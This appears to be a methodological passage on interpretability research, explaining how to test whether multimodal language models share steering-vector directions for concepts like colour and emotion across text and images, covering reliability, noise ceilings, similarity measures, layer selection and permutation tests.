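The probe succeeded because it used the data differently. A steering vector can serve as a simple probe. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding et al., 2026) projects new activations onto the normalised difference of means and classifies each by which side of the midpoint it falls on. Standard trained probes, such as logistic regression, also take account of how activations vary within each group. They give less weight to directions that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label, such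 as the subject of the picture, so they can remove variation that makes the difference of means noisy. But both methods will use an editing trace that always accompanies red.

This adjustment is a drawback when comparing directions. Activations vary in different ways in text and in images, so two probes can have different weights even when red shifts the activations in the same direction in both. Probes are better suited to testing whether a concept can be decoded, and that test must use scenes the probe wasn't trained on. Liu and colleagues made sure that no patient's activations appeared in both the training and test sets. The equivalent here is to keep both versions of a scene in the same set.

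A sparse autoencoder does not need pairs. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions out of a large dictionary, and the researcher looks for a dictionary entry that responds to red. A vector made from badly chosen photographs would mix red with sports cars, but a sparse autoencoder avoids this if the two have separate entries. However, the concept may be split across several entries. According to Kuli's summary of earlier work, researchers who applied the method to a speech synthesiser found emotion spread over several features.

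Choosing an entry also brings back the problem of confounded examples, because researchers usually identify entries by looking at the inputs that activate them. A dictionary trained on text may also fit image tokens badly simply because their activations are offset from those of text. This offset could have affected Venhoff and colleagues' finding that text and image representations converge at about layer 18, which rests partly on how well such a dictionary reconstructed the activations at image tokens.

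For colour and pose, where good pairs are available, the paired difference is the best starting point.

### Split-half reliability

A steering vector computed from 100 pairs is an estimate, and another 100 pairs would give a slightly different one. So even if the model uses the same direction for red in text and images, the two estimates will have a cosine similarity below 1. A researcher needs to know how low the cosine could fall through noise alone before concluding that the directions differ.

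The usual way to measure a vector's reliability is to divide the pairs at random into two halves, compute a vector from each half, and take the cosine between the two vectors. Averaging over many random divisions makes the result less dependent on any one of them. Zeng and colleagues report a split-half cosine of at least 0.91 for all their vectors except the image vectors for emotion and for left-right in Emu3.5 and Liquid, where it ranged from 0.45 to 0.84.

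These figures understate the reliability of the final vectors, because each half contains only 50 pairs. To correct for this, suppose that each half gives the true vector plus noise. Let S be the squared length of the true vector and T the average squared length of the noise. In a space with thousands of dimensions, independent noise vectors are almost perpendicular to one another and to the true vector, so the expected cosine between the halves is approximately

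r = S / (S + T)

Using all 100 pairs halves T. The reliability R of the full vector, meaning the cosine expected between two vectors that each come from a fresh set of 100 pairs, is therefore

R = S / (S + T/2) = 2r / (1 + r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists use to estimate the reliability of a full test from the agreement between its halves. A version of it also gives the number of pairs needed for a chosen reliability and, if the differences from individual pairs have similar lengths, the average cosine between two of those differences.

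| Cosine between halves of 50 pairs | Reliability of all 100 pairs | Implied cosine between two single pairs | Pairs needed for a reliability of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.02 | about 1,160 |
| 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.10 | about 180 |
| 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.17 | about 95 |

Averaging can thus produce a stable vector from pairs whose differences hardly agree. Even when the halves agree at 0.91, the differences from two single pairs would typically point about 80 degrees apart. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tested vectors from 250 examples per dataset and found that 29 to 43 percent of inputs moved opposite to the intended direction, depending on the type of prompt. Where the individual differences agreed more closely, the vectors had larger effects and fewer reversals.

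### The ceiling that noise sets

Noise lowers the cosine between a text vector and an image vector in a predictable way:

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(R(text) × R(image))

If the true directions are identical, the true cosine is 1, and the square root is the highest observed cosine the researcher should expect.

In Emu3.5, the text and image emotion vectors had a cosine of 0.09 in the middle layers, and the image vector was one of the unreliable ones. On the worst figures Zeng and colleagues report, the halves agree at 0.45 for images and 0.91 for text. The full vectors then have reliabilities of 0.62 and 0.95, and the ceiling is √(0.62 × 0.95), or about 0.77. If the image halves agree at 0.84, the most favourable figure, the ceiling is about 0.93. Both ceilings are far above 0.09, so noise alone does not explain the low cosine. Dividing 0.09 by each ceiling gives an estimated true cosine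 of between 0.10 and 0.12, which would still make the vectors close to perpendicular.

In UniAR, the two emotion vectors had a cosine of 0.47 with each other, and each had a split-half cosine of at least 0.91. The ceiling on the cosine between them is therefore at least 0.95, and correcting for noise raises the estimate to at most 0.49. Noisier vectors in Emu3.5 thus don't explain the difference between the two models.

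The calculation assumes that the errors in the two halves are independent, but a consistent side effect, such as an editing trace, appears in both. A random split therefore measures the reliability of v + u (the concept vector plus the side effect) rather than of v alone. High reliability shows that the vector is reproducible, but not that it represents the concept. UniAR's text vector for left and right failed to steer the model's text, even though its split-half cosine was at least 0.91.

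Splitting the data by a suspected nuisance variable exposes some of these side effects. Kuli built emotion vectors from recordings by ten speakers, then rebuilt them from two separate groups of five. Comparing different emotions across the two groups showed that about a third of the apparent similarity between emotion vectors came from shared speakers. Even the two vectors for anger had a cosine of only 0.65. For colour in images, one half could contain vehicles and the other clothes, or one half could come from an editing model and the other from a recolouring program. In text, one half could contrast scarlet with navy and the other crimson with azure. If the vectors from the two halves agree much less than those from a random split, the vector depends on the type of object, the editing method or the particular words.

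Errors must also be independent between modalities. If the sentences and pictures show the same 100 subjects, a quirk of that selection can affect both vectors and raise their cosine. Using different subjects for text and images prevents this. The formula also assumes that the pairs are interchangeable, so that a few extreme ones do not dominate the average. When reliability is very low, the corrected estimate is unstable and can exceed 1, so collecting more pairs is better than correcting.

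Reliability can differ between layers and between conditions, so the researcher should calculate the ceiling separately for each. The contrast between imagining a colour and being told not to think of it subtracts one difference from another. If the errors are independent, this doubles the noise variance, so it takes about twice as many trials to reach the same precision, and more if the subtraction also removes part of the signal. For recall from training, the number of objects with a well-known colour limits reliability, however many trials the researcher runs. A low cosine with the recall vector therefore means little until the researcher has compared it with that vector's ceiling.

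## Comparing the vectors layer by layer

A model with 36 layers yields 36 steering vectors for red from the sentences and another 36 from the photographs. At each layer ℓ, the researcher takes the cosine similarity between the two:

c(ℓ) = s_text(ℓ) · s_image(ℓ) / (‖s_text(ℓ)‖ ‖s_image(ℓ)‖)

Plotting c(ℓ) against depth gives a curve comparing text with images. The recall condition adds two more curves, comparing recall with text and recall with images. The square of the cosine is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, so a cosine of 0.60 means a share of 36 percent, and a cosine of 0.14 means about 2 percent.

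A curve that starts near zero and rises towards the middle layers may mean the model gradually brings its representations of text and images together. It may also mean the vectors from the early layers are noisier, so the researcher should plot the noise ceiling for each layer alongside the cosine. The cosine can fall in the last layers even if the model still represents the concept, because activations there increasingly concern the next token. A spike at a single layer is suspect because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so a direction that two conditions share usually persists for several layers.

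The curve compares vectors from the same layer, but these may be at different stages of processing. A vision encoder has already processed a picture before it reaches layer 1 of the language model, whereas a word has had almost no processing by then. An image vector from layer 2 might therefore match a text vector from layer 10. Comparing every image layer with every text layer would reveal such a match, but for 36 layers that means 1,296 cosines, some of which will be high by chance.

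### What random directions would give

The average cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is zero. If we rotate the space so that one vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other vector. That vector has length 1, so the squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, and since no axis is special, each square averages 1/d. Because the cosine averages zero, its standard deviation is 1/√d.

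UniAR has 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine between random vectors has a standard deviation of 0.016. Zeng and colleagues report 0.014 for Emu3.5 and 0.018 for Liquid, and count a cosine as above the baseline if it exceeds two standard deviations. In UniAR's middle layers, the text and image vectors for colour have a cosine of 0.60, which is 39 standard deviations above zero. The vectors for chaos have a cosine of 0.14, which is still nine standard deviations above zero, although the two vectors are 82 degrees apart. With this many dimensions, even a small cosine is clearly distinguishable from chance, so the researcher should report the size of the cosine as well as its significance.

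The baseline also assumes that all directions are equally likely. Real activations vary far more along some directions than along others, which makes chance resemblances larger. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the main axes of variation, two independent vectors have cosines with a standard deviation of about 1/√d_eff, where

d_eff = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

This effective dimension equals d only if all the variances are equal. If a model with 4,096 dimensions had an effective dimension of 100, the standard deviation of the cosine would be 0.1, and a cosine of 0.14 would be unremarkable. A cosine should therefore at least exceed the random-direction baseline, and comparing it with the cosines between vectors for different concepts is a stricter test.

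### Why raw activations mislead

Zeng and colleagues tested what the comparison would pick up if they skipped the subtraction and compared the activation for a red sentence directly with the activation for a red picture. They took random tokens from their sentences and images and averaged the cosines between pairs of them in the middle layers.

| Tokens compared | UniAR | Emu3.5 | Liquid |
|---|---|---|---|
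| Two text tokens | 0.75 raw, 0.17 centred | 0.36 raw, 0.15 centred | 0.51 raw, 0.09 centred |
| Two image tokens | 0.74 raw, 0.16 centred | 0.45 raw, 0.18 centred | 0.50 raw, 0.07 centred |
| One of each | 0.65 raw, −0.17 centred | 0.17 raw, −0.16 centred | 0.42 raw, −0.08 centred |

In UniAR, a random text token and a random image token have a cosine of 0.65, higher than the 0.60 between the two steering vectors for colour. This is due to anisotropy, the tendency of a model's activations to point in similar directions whatever their content. UniAR's activations all share a large common component, which dominates the cosine between any two of them. A raw cosine of 0.66 between a red sentence and a red picture would therefore be almost no evidence that the model represents red the same way in both.

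Centring removes much of the common component. Zeng and colleagues rescaled each activation to length 1, then subtracted the midpoint between the average text activation and the average image activation. Using the midpoint stops the modality with more tokens from pulling the centre towards itself. They rescaled first because text activations are about 19 times as long as image activations in Emu3.5, and would otherwise have dominated the result. (For steering vectors, subtraction still comes first.)

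The negative values reflect the modality gap, the separation of text and image activations into different regions. They do not mean that the model represents text and pictures in opposite ways. Subtracting the midpoint between the text and image averages puts those averages at equal distances on opposite sides of the origin. Text tokens then share a small component that image tokens have with the opposite sign.

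The centred cosines for UniAR can be closely estimated from the raw ones. The squared distance from the midpoint between the two modality averages to either average is (0.75 + 0.74 − 2 × 0.65)/4, or about 0.048. The part of a text activation not shared with other text has a squared length of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The expected cosine between two centred text activations is therefore 0.048/(0.048 + 0.25), or about 0.16, and Zeng and colleagues measured 0.17. Subtracting each modality's own average instead would bring all three cosines close to zero. Steering vectors need no centring, because the subtraction that produces them cancels any constant.

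### Apples, oranges and white noise

Vectors made by subtracting a baseline rely on that baseline for centring. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* tested whether such vectors can be used to distinguish matching pictures from mismatched ones at each layer. The researchers computed text vectors for "apple" and "orange" in two VLMs, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL 3 8B. For the images, they used 100 photographs of apples, 100 photographs of oranges and 100 images of white noise. They subtracted the average activation for a grey image from the activation at every patch, then compared the results with the text vectors.

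The researchers measured the cosine between the text vector and the average of all the patches in an image, and between the text vector and the single patch that matched it best. If text and images share a representation of each fruit, the vector for "apple" should be closer to images of apples than to images of oranges, and the vector for "orange" should show the reverse. They checked the differences with a permutation test, which reassigns the labels at random many times and counts how often the shuffled labels produce a gap as large as the real one.

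With the average over patches, Gemma passed at the 0.01 level in layers 1 to 15 and 22 to 34. In layers 16 to 21, this measure no longer distinguished the two fruits, and both text vectors were closer to white noise than to photographs of either fruit. With the best-matching patch, the fruits were distinguishable at every layer, although the gap was much smaller in the middle layers. InternVL passed on both measures at every layer.

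The researchers conclude that the problem in Gemma's middle layers comes from how patches combine, not from the individual patches. One possible cause is the content common to all photographs, which the grey baseline does not remove. If this common part points away from the text vectors in those layers, every photograph will score below white noise. Averaging the patches would strengthen this effect, because it preserves the common part but dilutes content specific to a few patches. Subtracting the average orange photograph from the average apple photograph would remove the common part.

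Gemma's curves also fluctuated sharply from layer to layer and sometimes fell below zero, and the cosines for "apple" and "orange" were on different scales, so no fixed cut-off, such as 0.3, could have separated matches from mismatches. Using the best-matching patch also raises the score of every image, even white noise, because it takes the highest of many cosines. With either measure, only the difference between matching and mismatched images is informative. The experiment covers just two concepts, and since apples and oranges usually differ in colour as well as in kind, it can't show which attribute produced the match.

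### Measures that ignore rotation

Cosine similarity can only compare vectors that lie in the same space. Separately trained networks have no common axes and often differ in their number of dimensions, so researchers instead compare how the inputs relate to one another within each network. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever data they were trained on. They gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models, then checked whether pictures with similar vectors in the vision model had captions with similar vectors in the language model.

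Their main measure is the overlap between mutual nearest neighbours:

mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_text(i) ∩ N_image(i)| / k

Here n is the number of picture-caption pairs, N_text(i) is the set of the k captions nearest to caption i, and N_image(i) is the corresponding set for the pictures. A score of 1 means the two models agree on every neighbour. With 1,024 pairs and k = 10, the highest score between a vision model and a language model was 0.16, an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Unrelated models would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

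Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses all the similarities instead of only the nearest neighbours. For each model, the researcher centres the activations and makes a table K of the inner products between every two inputs. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long vectors:

CKA = ⟨K_text, K_image⟩ / (‖K_text‖ ‖K_image‖)

Rotating all the activations of one model leaves its inner products unchanged, so it changes neither measure. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* notes that methods for comparing representations are often unaffected by translation, scaling and rotation. This is useful for comparing two separate models, because their axes are arbitrary, but within a single model it can hide the difference the test is meant to detect.

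Suppose that a model has two dimensions and represents three colours as follows.

| | Red | Orange | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (−1, 0) |
| Images | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, −1) |

The image activations are the text activations rotated by 90 degrees. In both modalities, red is 0.63 from orange and 2 from blue, and each colour's nearest neighbour is the same in text as in images. The neighbour overlap and CKA are therefore both 1. But the vector from blue to red is (2, 0) in text and (0, 2) in images, so the two steering vectors are perpendicular. Adding the text vector to an image activation would not move it towards red.

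Huh and colleagues give an example of agreement between relations, using colours. They derived one arrangement from how often colours occur together in photographs and another from language models, and both roughly matched the arrangement people perceive.

Scores calculated over whole inputs are weak evidence about a single attribute. The nearest neighbours of a picture of a red car are probably other cars, so the overlap could be high even if the model has unrelated directions for red in text and images. To study colour, the researcher should calculate the relations among vectors for individual colours, using at least a dozen or so to give the comparison some precision.

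A relational measure can compare two networks that have no directions in common. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, used one to compare Qwen3-32B, a language model trained only on text, with DINOv2, a vision encoder trained only on images. Asking the language model to imagine seeing a caption's content increased its neighbour overlap with the vision encoder, but only when the researchers averaged the activations over the 128 tokens it then wrote. Without that continuation, the same cue reduced the overlap. Replacing the sensory words in longer continuations with neutral ones also reduced it. The instruction therefore brought the relations among captions closer to those among pictures through the text that the model wrote.

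The number of inputs affects both measures. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the collection from 1,024 samples to millions. With k small and fixed, the overlap between modalities fell, while the overlap between models of the same modality held steady. With k set to one percent of the collection, the overlap between modalities held steady too. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) explain at least part of the fall: the ten nearest neighbours in a larger collection lie closer to the input, so the models must agree on finer distinctions for their neighbours to overlap.

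CKA can be misleadingly high when there are too few inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the score for unrelated representations rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs. If random activations are spread evenly over d dimensions, chance CKA for n inputs is roughly d/(n + d), or about 0.95 for 200 inputs and 4,096 dimensions. Real activations have a lower effective dimension and so a lower chance level, but a high CKA from 100 minimal pairs (200 inputs) may still be due to chance.

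| Measure | What it compares | Differences it misses | Score by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of steering vectors | Two directions in one space | Length, and a constant offset between modalities | 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√d for random directions |
| CKA | All similarities among the inputs | Rotation, offset and overall scale | About d/(n + d) for evenly spread random activations |
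| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which inputs are closest to which | Any change that preserves the nearest neighbours | k/(n − 1) |

Above-chance scores are easier to interpret alongside a comparison within one modality. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that separately trained vision and language models can align more closely than the two halves of a vision-language model that were trained to match each other. The separately trained models still aligned much less closely than two models of the same modality.

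### Choosing the best layer afterwards

A researcher who calculates 36 cosines and reports the highest will overstate the similarity. In UniAR, if the layers were independent and all the directions random, at least one layer's cosine would be more than two standard deviations above zero 56 percent of the time. The highest of the 36 cosines would average about 0.033, just over that threshold. The highest across all 1,296 pairs of layers would average about 0.05.

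Neighbouring layers are correlated because most of the residual stream at one layer carries over to the next. This reduces the effective number of comparisons, so the best score is less inflated than these figures suggest. Ten adjacent layers with high cosines also provide much less evidence than ten independent results would. Averaging the cosines over a range of layers is a fair way to summarise them, but it hardly reduces the noise. If the errors at four layers have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, the average of the four cosines has a standard deviation 96 percent as large as that of a single cosine.

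Gröger and colleagues propose a correction for studies that report the best-scoring pair of layers, as Huh and colleagues did. They shuffle which picture belongs with which caption, using the same shuffle at every layer to preserve the correlations between layers. They then recompute all the scores and record the highest. Repeating this K times shows how high the best score gets when pictures and captions don't correspond. If b of the K shuffled maxima equal or exceed the unshuffled maximum, the p-value is (1 + b)/(K + 1).

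Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86, which seemed to support the idea that better models converge. The correction lowered it to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but that there is little evidence that their overall geometry converges.

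Shi and colleagues dispute the second part of this conclusion. They show that the chance level of the highest score rises with the effective dimension of the activations, so subtracting it can remove a real trend along with the inflation. For the LLaMA-1 models, the correction turned a rising trend with model size (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85), and they could predict the drop from the features of each model taken alone. When they fixed the layer in advance, at mid depth or at the end, the correction did not change the direction of the CKA trend. It is therefore unclear whether the overall geometry converges.

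The correction has to be changed for steering vectors because each one is an average within one modality, so shuffling which sentence goes with which picture has no effect on it. The researcher can instead swap red and blue in a random half of the image pairs, using the same swaps at every layer, then recompute the image vectors and record their highest cosine with the text vectors. With 200 repetitions, the real maximum is significant at the 0.05 level if no more than nine of the maxima from swapped data equal or exceed it. Unlike the random-direction baseline, this test accounts for the model's own anisotropy, but it does not rule out a resemblance that vectors for different concepts would also show.

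To avoid the problem, the researcher can use 50 of the pairs to find the layer with the highest cosine and the other 50 to measure the cosine at that layer. A simpler solution is to choose the layers before looking at any results. Zeng and colleagues fixed three ranges of layers for every concept, centred roughly at a quarter, half and three quarters of the model's depth, and averaged the cosines within each. In UniAR these are layers 7 to 10, 16 to 19 and 25 to 28.

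## Ruling out similarity that different concepts would also show

Suppose the text and image vectors for red have a cosine of 0.30, far above the random baseline. The text vector for red might also have a cosine of 0.30 with the image vector for cleanness or sitting, in which case the similarity would not be specific to red. Comparing the vectors with random directions does not rule this out, because vectors for different concepts resemble one another much more than random directions do.

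In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the cosines between vectors for 500 different concepts at layer 37 of Gemma-3-27B have a mean of 0.032 and a standard deviation of 0.281. That standard deviation is about 20 times the 0.014 expected for random directions in the model's 5,376 dimensions. If the cosines are roughly normally distributed, half of all pairs exceed 0.027, the two-standard-deviation threshold for random directions, and about one pair in twenty exceeds 0.5. Random vectors would have the same standard deviation in a space of only 13 dimensions. The axis that may track confidence accounts for about 40 percent of the average squared cosine.

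These figures compare text vectors with other text vectors, all made from the same prompt template by subtracting a baseline. They can't serve as the reference for comparing text with images, where the spread may be smaller. A researcher has to measure that spread using the vectors from the experiment itself.

Vectors that contrast two poles overlap too. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) studied 28 semantic scales in three sizes of Gemma 3. Moving a word along one scale's vector also changed how the model rated the word on other scales, and this side effect grew with the cosine between the two scales' vectors. In the 1B model, the side effects for the most closely aligned scales averaged 10 percentage points. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) compares each vector's effect on its own scale with its largest effect on any other,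 using 32 scales in Qwen3 models. Even with perfectly built vectors, a text vector for one concept could therefore resemble an image vector for another because the model relates the two concepts.

### The concept-by-concept matrix

When *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* compared apples with oranges, each fruit had one rival. A matrix extends the comparison to every pair of concepts in the study. Each row is a text vector, each column is an image vector, and each cell is the cosine between the two:

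M(i, j) = cos(text vector for concept i, image vector for concept j)

The diagonal contains the within-concept similarities, such as the similarity between red-blue in text and red-blue in images. The other cells contain the across-concept similarities. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Text vector | Image: red-blue | Image: green-yellow | Image: standing-sitting | Image: left-right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
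| Red-blue | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Green-yellow | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Standing-sitting | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Left-right | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Red-blue and standing-sitting both have a margin of 0.15 over their closest rivals (0.55 against 0.40, and 0.20 against 0.05). So despite red-blue's much higher cosine, the evidence that the model shares something specific to the concept is no stronger for red-blue than for standing-sitting. Green-yellow has a margin of 0.10. Left-right fails because its margin is −0.03.

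The 0.40 is not necessarily an error, because the four cells that involve only colour contrasts average 0.46, while the cells that pair a colour with a pose or a location are all at 0.05. The 0.40 supports the claim that text and images share a representation of colour in general. For a claim about red and blue specifically, it is the baseline that their cosine must exceed.

The signs of the across-concept cells depend on an arbitrary choice, because a researcher can compute the green-yellow vectors from yellow to green or from green to yellow. If the researcher reverses the direction for both text and images, the diagonal cell stays the same, but the other cells in that row and column change sign. If all the cells in the example are positive, the across-concept mean is 0.11, and reversing green-yellow would change it to −0.06. The result would look better although the model had not changed.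 The researcher should therefore ignore the signs of the across-concept cells when looking for rivals, but must keep the signs of the diagonal cells, since a negative one would mean that the text and image vectors point towards opposite colours.

### Testing the whole matrix

The simplest summary is the within-concept mean minus the across-concept mean, which in the example is 0.32 − 0.11 = 0.21. This comparison comes from brain imaging. *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses* (Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues, 2013) describes how researchers correlate patterns of brain activity from separate scans, following a method Haxby and colleagues introduced in 2001. If the patterns for faces correlate more with each other than with the patterns for houses, the activity distinguishes faces from houses.

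The size of the gap depends on which concepts the researcher includes. For example, replacing green-yellow with an attribute that had the same diagonal value but no relation to red-blue would widen the gap from 0.21 to 0.27. A gap is therefore hard to interpret without the list of concepts, and gaps from studies with different lists aren't directly comparable.

In nearest-neighbour retrieval, the researcher checks whether each text vector has its highest cosine with the image vector for the same concept. In the example, this is true for three of the four concepts, and the chance rate is one in four. If the rows were independent, guessing would do at least this well about 5 percent of the time. The researcher should also check the columns, matching each image vector to its nearest text vector, because one image vector may be unusually similar to all the text vectors and be the nearest match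 in several rows. Retrieval is harder with more concepts, and the chance rate is below 1 percent for the 150 objects on which Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues report nearest-match rates. Retrieval doesn't measure margins, so a correct match that leads by 0.01 counts as much as one that leads by 0.15.

To run a permutation test on the matrix, the researcher pairs the image vectors with the text vectors in every possible way and counts how many pairings give a within-concept mean at least as high as the correct one. Because every pairing uses the same vectors, the test accounts for how similar these vectors are to one another overall. Four concepts have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 pairings, including the correct one, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/24, or 0.042. The example reaches this minimum because the correct pairing has the highest mean, 0.32, and the next best has 0.29. Three concepts have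 only six pairings, so they cannot reach the 0.05 level. Eight concepts have 40,320, which allows a p-value as low as 0.000025.

The example passes even though left-right fails, because the test covers the whole set. If the researcher tests a single concept this way, its text vector has a 1/n probability of matching the right image vector by chance, where n is the number of concepts. Reaching the 0.05 level therefore takes at least 20 concepts, and more if the researcher tests several of them individually. Xing and colleagues used six emotions, which allow 720 pairings, and required the correct pairing to lie at least two standard deviations above the shuffled ones.

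Differences in noise can also create or hide a margin. If the image vector for standing-sitting had a reliability of 0.60 and every other vector had 0.95, noise would lower the standing-sitting column more than the others. Dividing each cell by its ceiling corrects for this. The standing-sitting cell would rise from 0.20 to 0.26 and its margin from 0.15 to 0.21, while the red-blue margin would barely change.

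### Close rivals

Some concepts should have similar representations. Crimson and scarlet are both red, so a model that gave them unrelated directions could not apply what it had learned about one to the other. If the matrix contains both, both will have small margins, even if the model represents each one the same way in text and images.

Savietto and colleagues measured this kind of resemblance in the VLMs Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They took 2,916 of their single-shape pictures, which covered six colours, six shapes and 81 positions, and computed a vector for each of the 36 combinations of colour and shape, such as "red square". To compare colours more finely, they also computed vectors for 100 hues spaced evenly around the colour wheel, using pictures of a centred square.

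They also tested the vectors for the six basic colours on 60 photographs of real objects. They replaced the component of the activations along the true colour's vector with an equal component along another colour's vector. The models then reported the new colour in 85 to 96 percent of attempts. The same procedure with shapes worked at most 26 percent of the time.

Among the 36 vectors, two combinations with the same colour or the same shape were more similar than two that had neither in common, and it made little difference which colour or shape they shared. Among the 100 hues, similarity fell steadily up to about 90 degrees around the colour wheel, then rose again for hues further away, so a hue on the opposite side of the wheel is not necessarily the least similar one. Hues that English speakers call green clustered tightly.

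The models also made more mistakes when the vectors overlapped more. In a visual search task, they had to say whether a picture of many coloured shapes contained, for example, a purple heart. For each picture, Savietto and colleagues calculated the highest cosine between the target's vector and the vector of any other shape present. They then grouped pictures with similar values and measured the accuracy in each group. As the cosine rose, accuracy fell both when the target was present (correlations of −0.90 to −0.97) and when it was absent (−0.69 to −0.88), so the models missed more targets and also reported more that weren't there.

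These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Grouping the pictures averages out most of the variation between them, so the correlation for individual pictures would be weaker. The shapes whose vectors were similar to the target's also shared a colour or a shape with it, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of overlapping vectors from the effect of a shared feature.

A colour-matching task gives better evidence because it compares the vectors with a simpler explanation, distance on the colour wheel. The models saw 4 to 12 coloured squares and a separate target colour, and chose the square most like the target. Savietto and colleagues measured a model's confidence by how far the score of its chosen answer exceeded the average score of the others. They then calculated how much more similar the chosen colour was to the target than the other colours were, using first the cosines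 between vectors and then distance on the colour wheel. The vector measure correlated more strongly with confidence (0.78 to 0.84) than the colour-wheel measure did (0.60 to 0.66). The two measures predicted which square a model would choose about equally well, with 67 to 75 percent accuracy.

When red scores no higher than orange in the matrix, the cause may be that the model doesn't separate them well, which would not count against a shared direction for red. A good set of concepts includes some that are similar to the one being tested and some that are not, and the researcher should report the margins over each group separately. Savietto and colleagues analysed only vectors from images, so it is unclear whether text vectors for neighbouring hues overlap as much.

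Two colour contrasts are poor controls for each other because their vectors can be similar even when the contrasts are different. If red, orange and blue had orthogonal vectors of equal length, the vector from blue to red and the vector from blue to orange would still have a cosine of 0.5, because both subtract blue. No two contrasts in a matrix should therefore share an endpoint. Contrasts with four different colours can also overlap. If a model arranged hues in a perfect circle, with red at 0 degrees, yellow at 60, green at 120 and blue at 240, the vector from blue to red would point at 30 degrees and the vector from green to yellow at 0 degrees, so their cosine would be 0.87. The actual value will differ because the arrangement in real models is warped and occupies more than two dimensions, but a matrix should still include several attributes besides colour.

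### Components common to every edit

An editing model might leave slightly more contrast in every picture that it edits towards the first pole of a pair, whether the edit concerns colour, pose or size. Every image vector then contains the same extra component, k. The text vectors may have a common component of their own, c, for instance if the word for the first pole is usually the more frequent one. If k and c happen to point in similar directions, all the dot products in the matrix rise by about the same amount, k · c. The within-concept similarities then look impressive, but the across-concept similarities are just as inflated, so the gap between the two means is unaffected. (Cosines also depend on the lengths of the vectors, so for them this is only approximately true.)

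If k and c are unrelated, the common component lowers the cosines instead, because it adds length to the vectors without adding similarity. For example, if k in the image vectors is as long as the concept's own component and perpendicular to it, a cosine of 0.55 without k falls to 0.39.

To detect such a component, the researcher can add a sham contrast to the matrix. This contrast uses pairs of pictures that went through the two kinds of edit but show the same attribute. The sham contrast's image vector should have a cosine near zero with every text vector and with the image vectors for the real concepts.

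Another common response is to subtract the average of all the image vectors from each one, and to do the same for the text vectors. This removes the common component, but it also changes what the cells mean. Let t be any text vector, let g₁ to gₙ be the image vectors, and let ḡ be their average. After the subtraction, the dot products in the row for t add up to

Σⱼ t · (gⱼ − ḡ) = t · (Σⱼ gⱼ − nḡ) = 0

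because nḡ is the sum of the image vectors. Every row sums to zero, whatever the model represents. If the diagonal cell is positive, the other cells must be negative on average, so negative values there prove nothing. In particular, they don't show that the model treats two concepts as opposites. Converting the dot products to cosines divides each cell by positive lengths, which can change the sums but not the signs.

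Garrido and colleagues demonstrated the problem with simulated brain responses to faces and houses in two sets of scans. The responses to faces had a correlation of 0.7 between the two sets. All the other correlations, including the house-house correlation, were 0.3, to represent activity common to both conditions. Subtracting the average response from each set made the response to houses look specific when it was not. The house-house correlation became as high as the face-face correlation, and the correlations between faces and houses became negative.

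The invented matrix, whose cells are all positive, shows the same effect. If its cells are dot products between vectors of length 1, subtracting the average text vector from the text vectors and the average image vector from the image vectors lowers the cell for red-blue in text and standing-sitting in images from 0.05 to −0.14. The diagonal cell for left-right rises from 0.02 to 0.10, the highest value in its row, so a concept that failed now appears to pass. The gap between the within-concept and across-concept means stays at 0.21, and the permutation test gives the same result, because the subtraction changes the total for every pairing by the same amount. Subtracting the averages can therefore change conclusions about individual concepts without affecting tests of the whole matrix.

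Xing and colleagues subtract an average in this way, taken over their six emotions. Their matching text and image vectors have cosines of 0.15 to 0.31. If the vectors had similar lengths before normalisation, the subtraction forces the cosines for mismatched emotions to average between about −0.03 and −0.06.

Garrido and colleagues recommend working with the original data where possible. Another option is to estimate the common component from material outside the matrix, such as twenty unrelated contrasts, so that the rows no longer have to sum to zero. Xing and colleagues do something similar after subtracting the average. They find the main directions in which activations vary across neutral inputs, taking enough to cover at least half of the variance, and remove them from the emotion vectors.

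### Pleasant and unpleasant poles

Several of the concepts that Zeng and colleagues studied have one pole that most people prefer: happy over sad, clean over dirty, peaceful over chaotic. A vector from dirty to clean could partly be a vector from unpleasant to pleasant. If the model uses the same representation of pleasantness for text and images, its text and image vectors for cleanness will resemble each other even if it has no shared representation of cleanness.

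Xing and colleagues found that the main axis of variation among their vectors for six emotions accounted for 30 to 46 percent of the variance. The emotions' positions along this axis generally matched people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, whether the vectors came from stories or from pictures.

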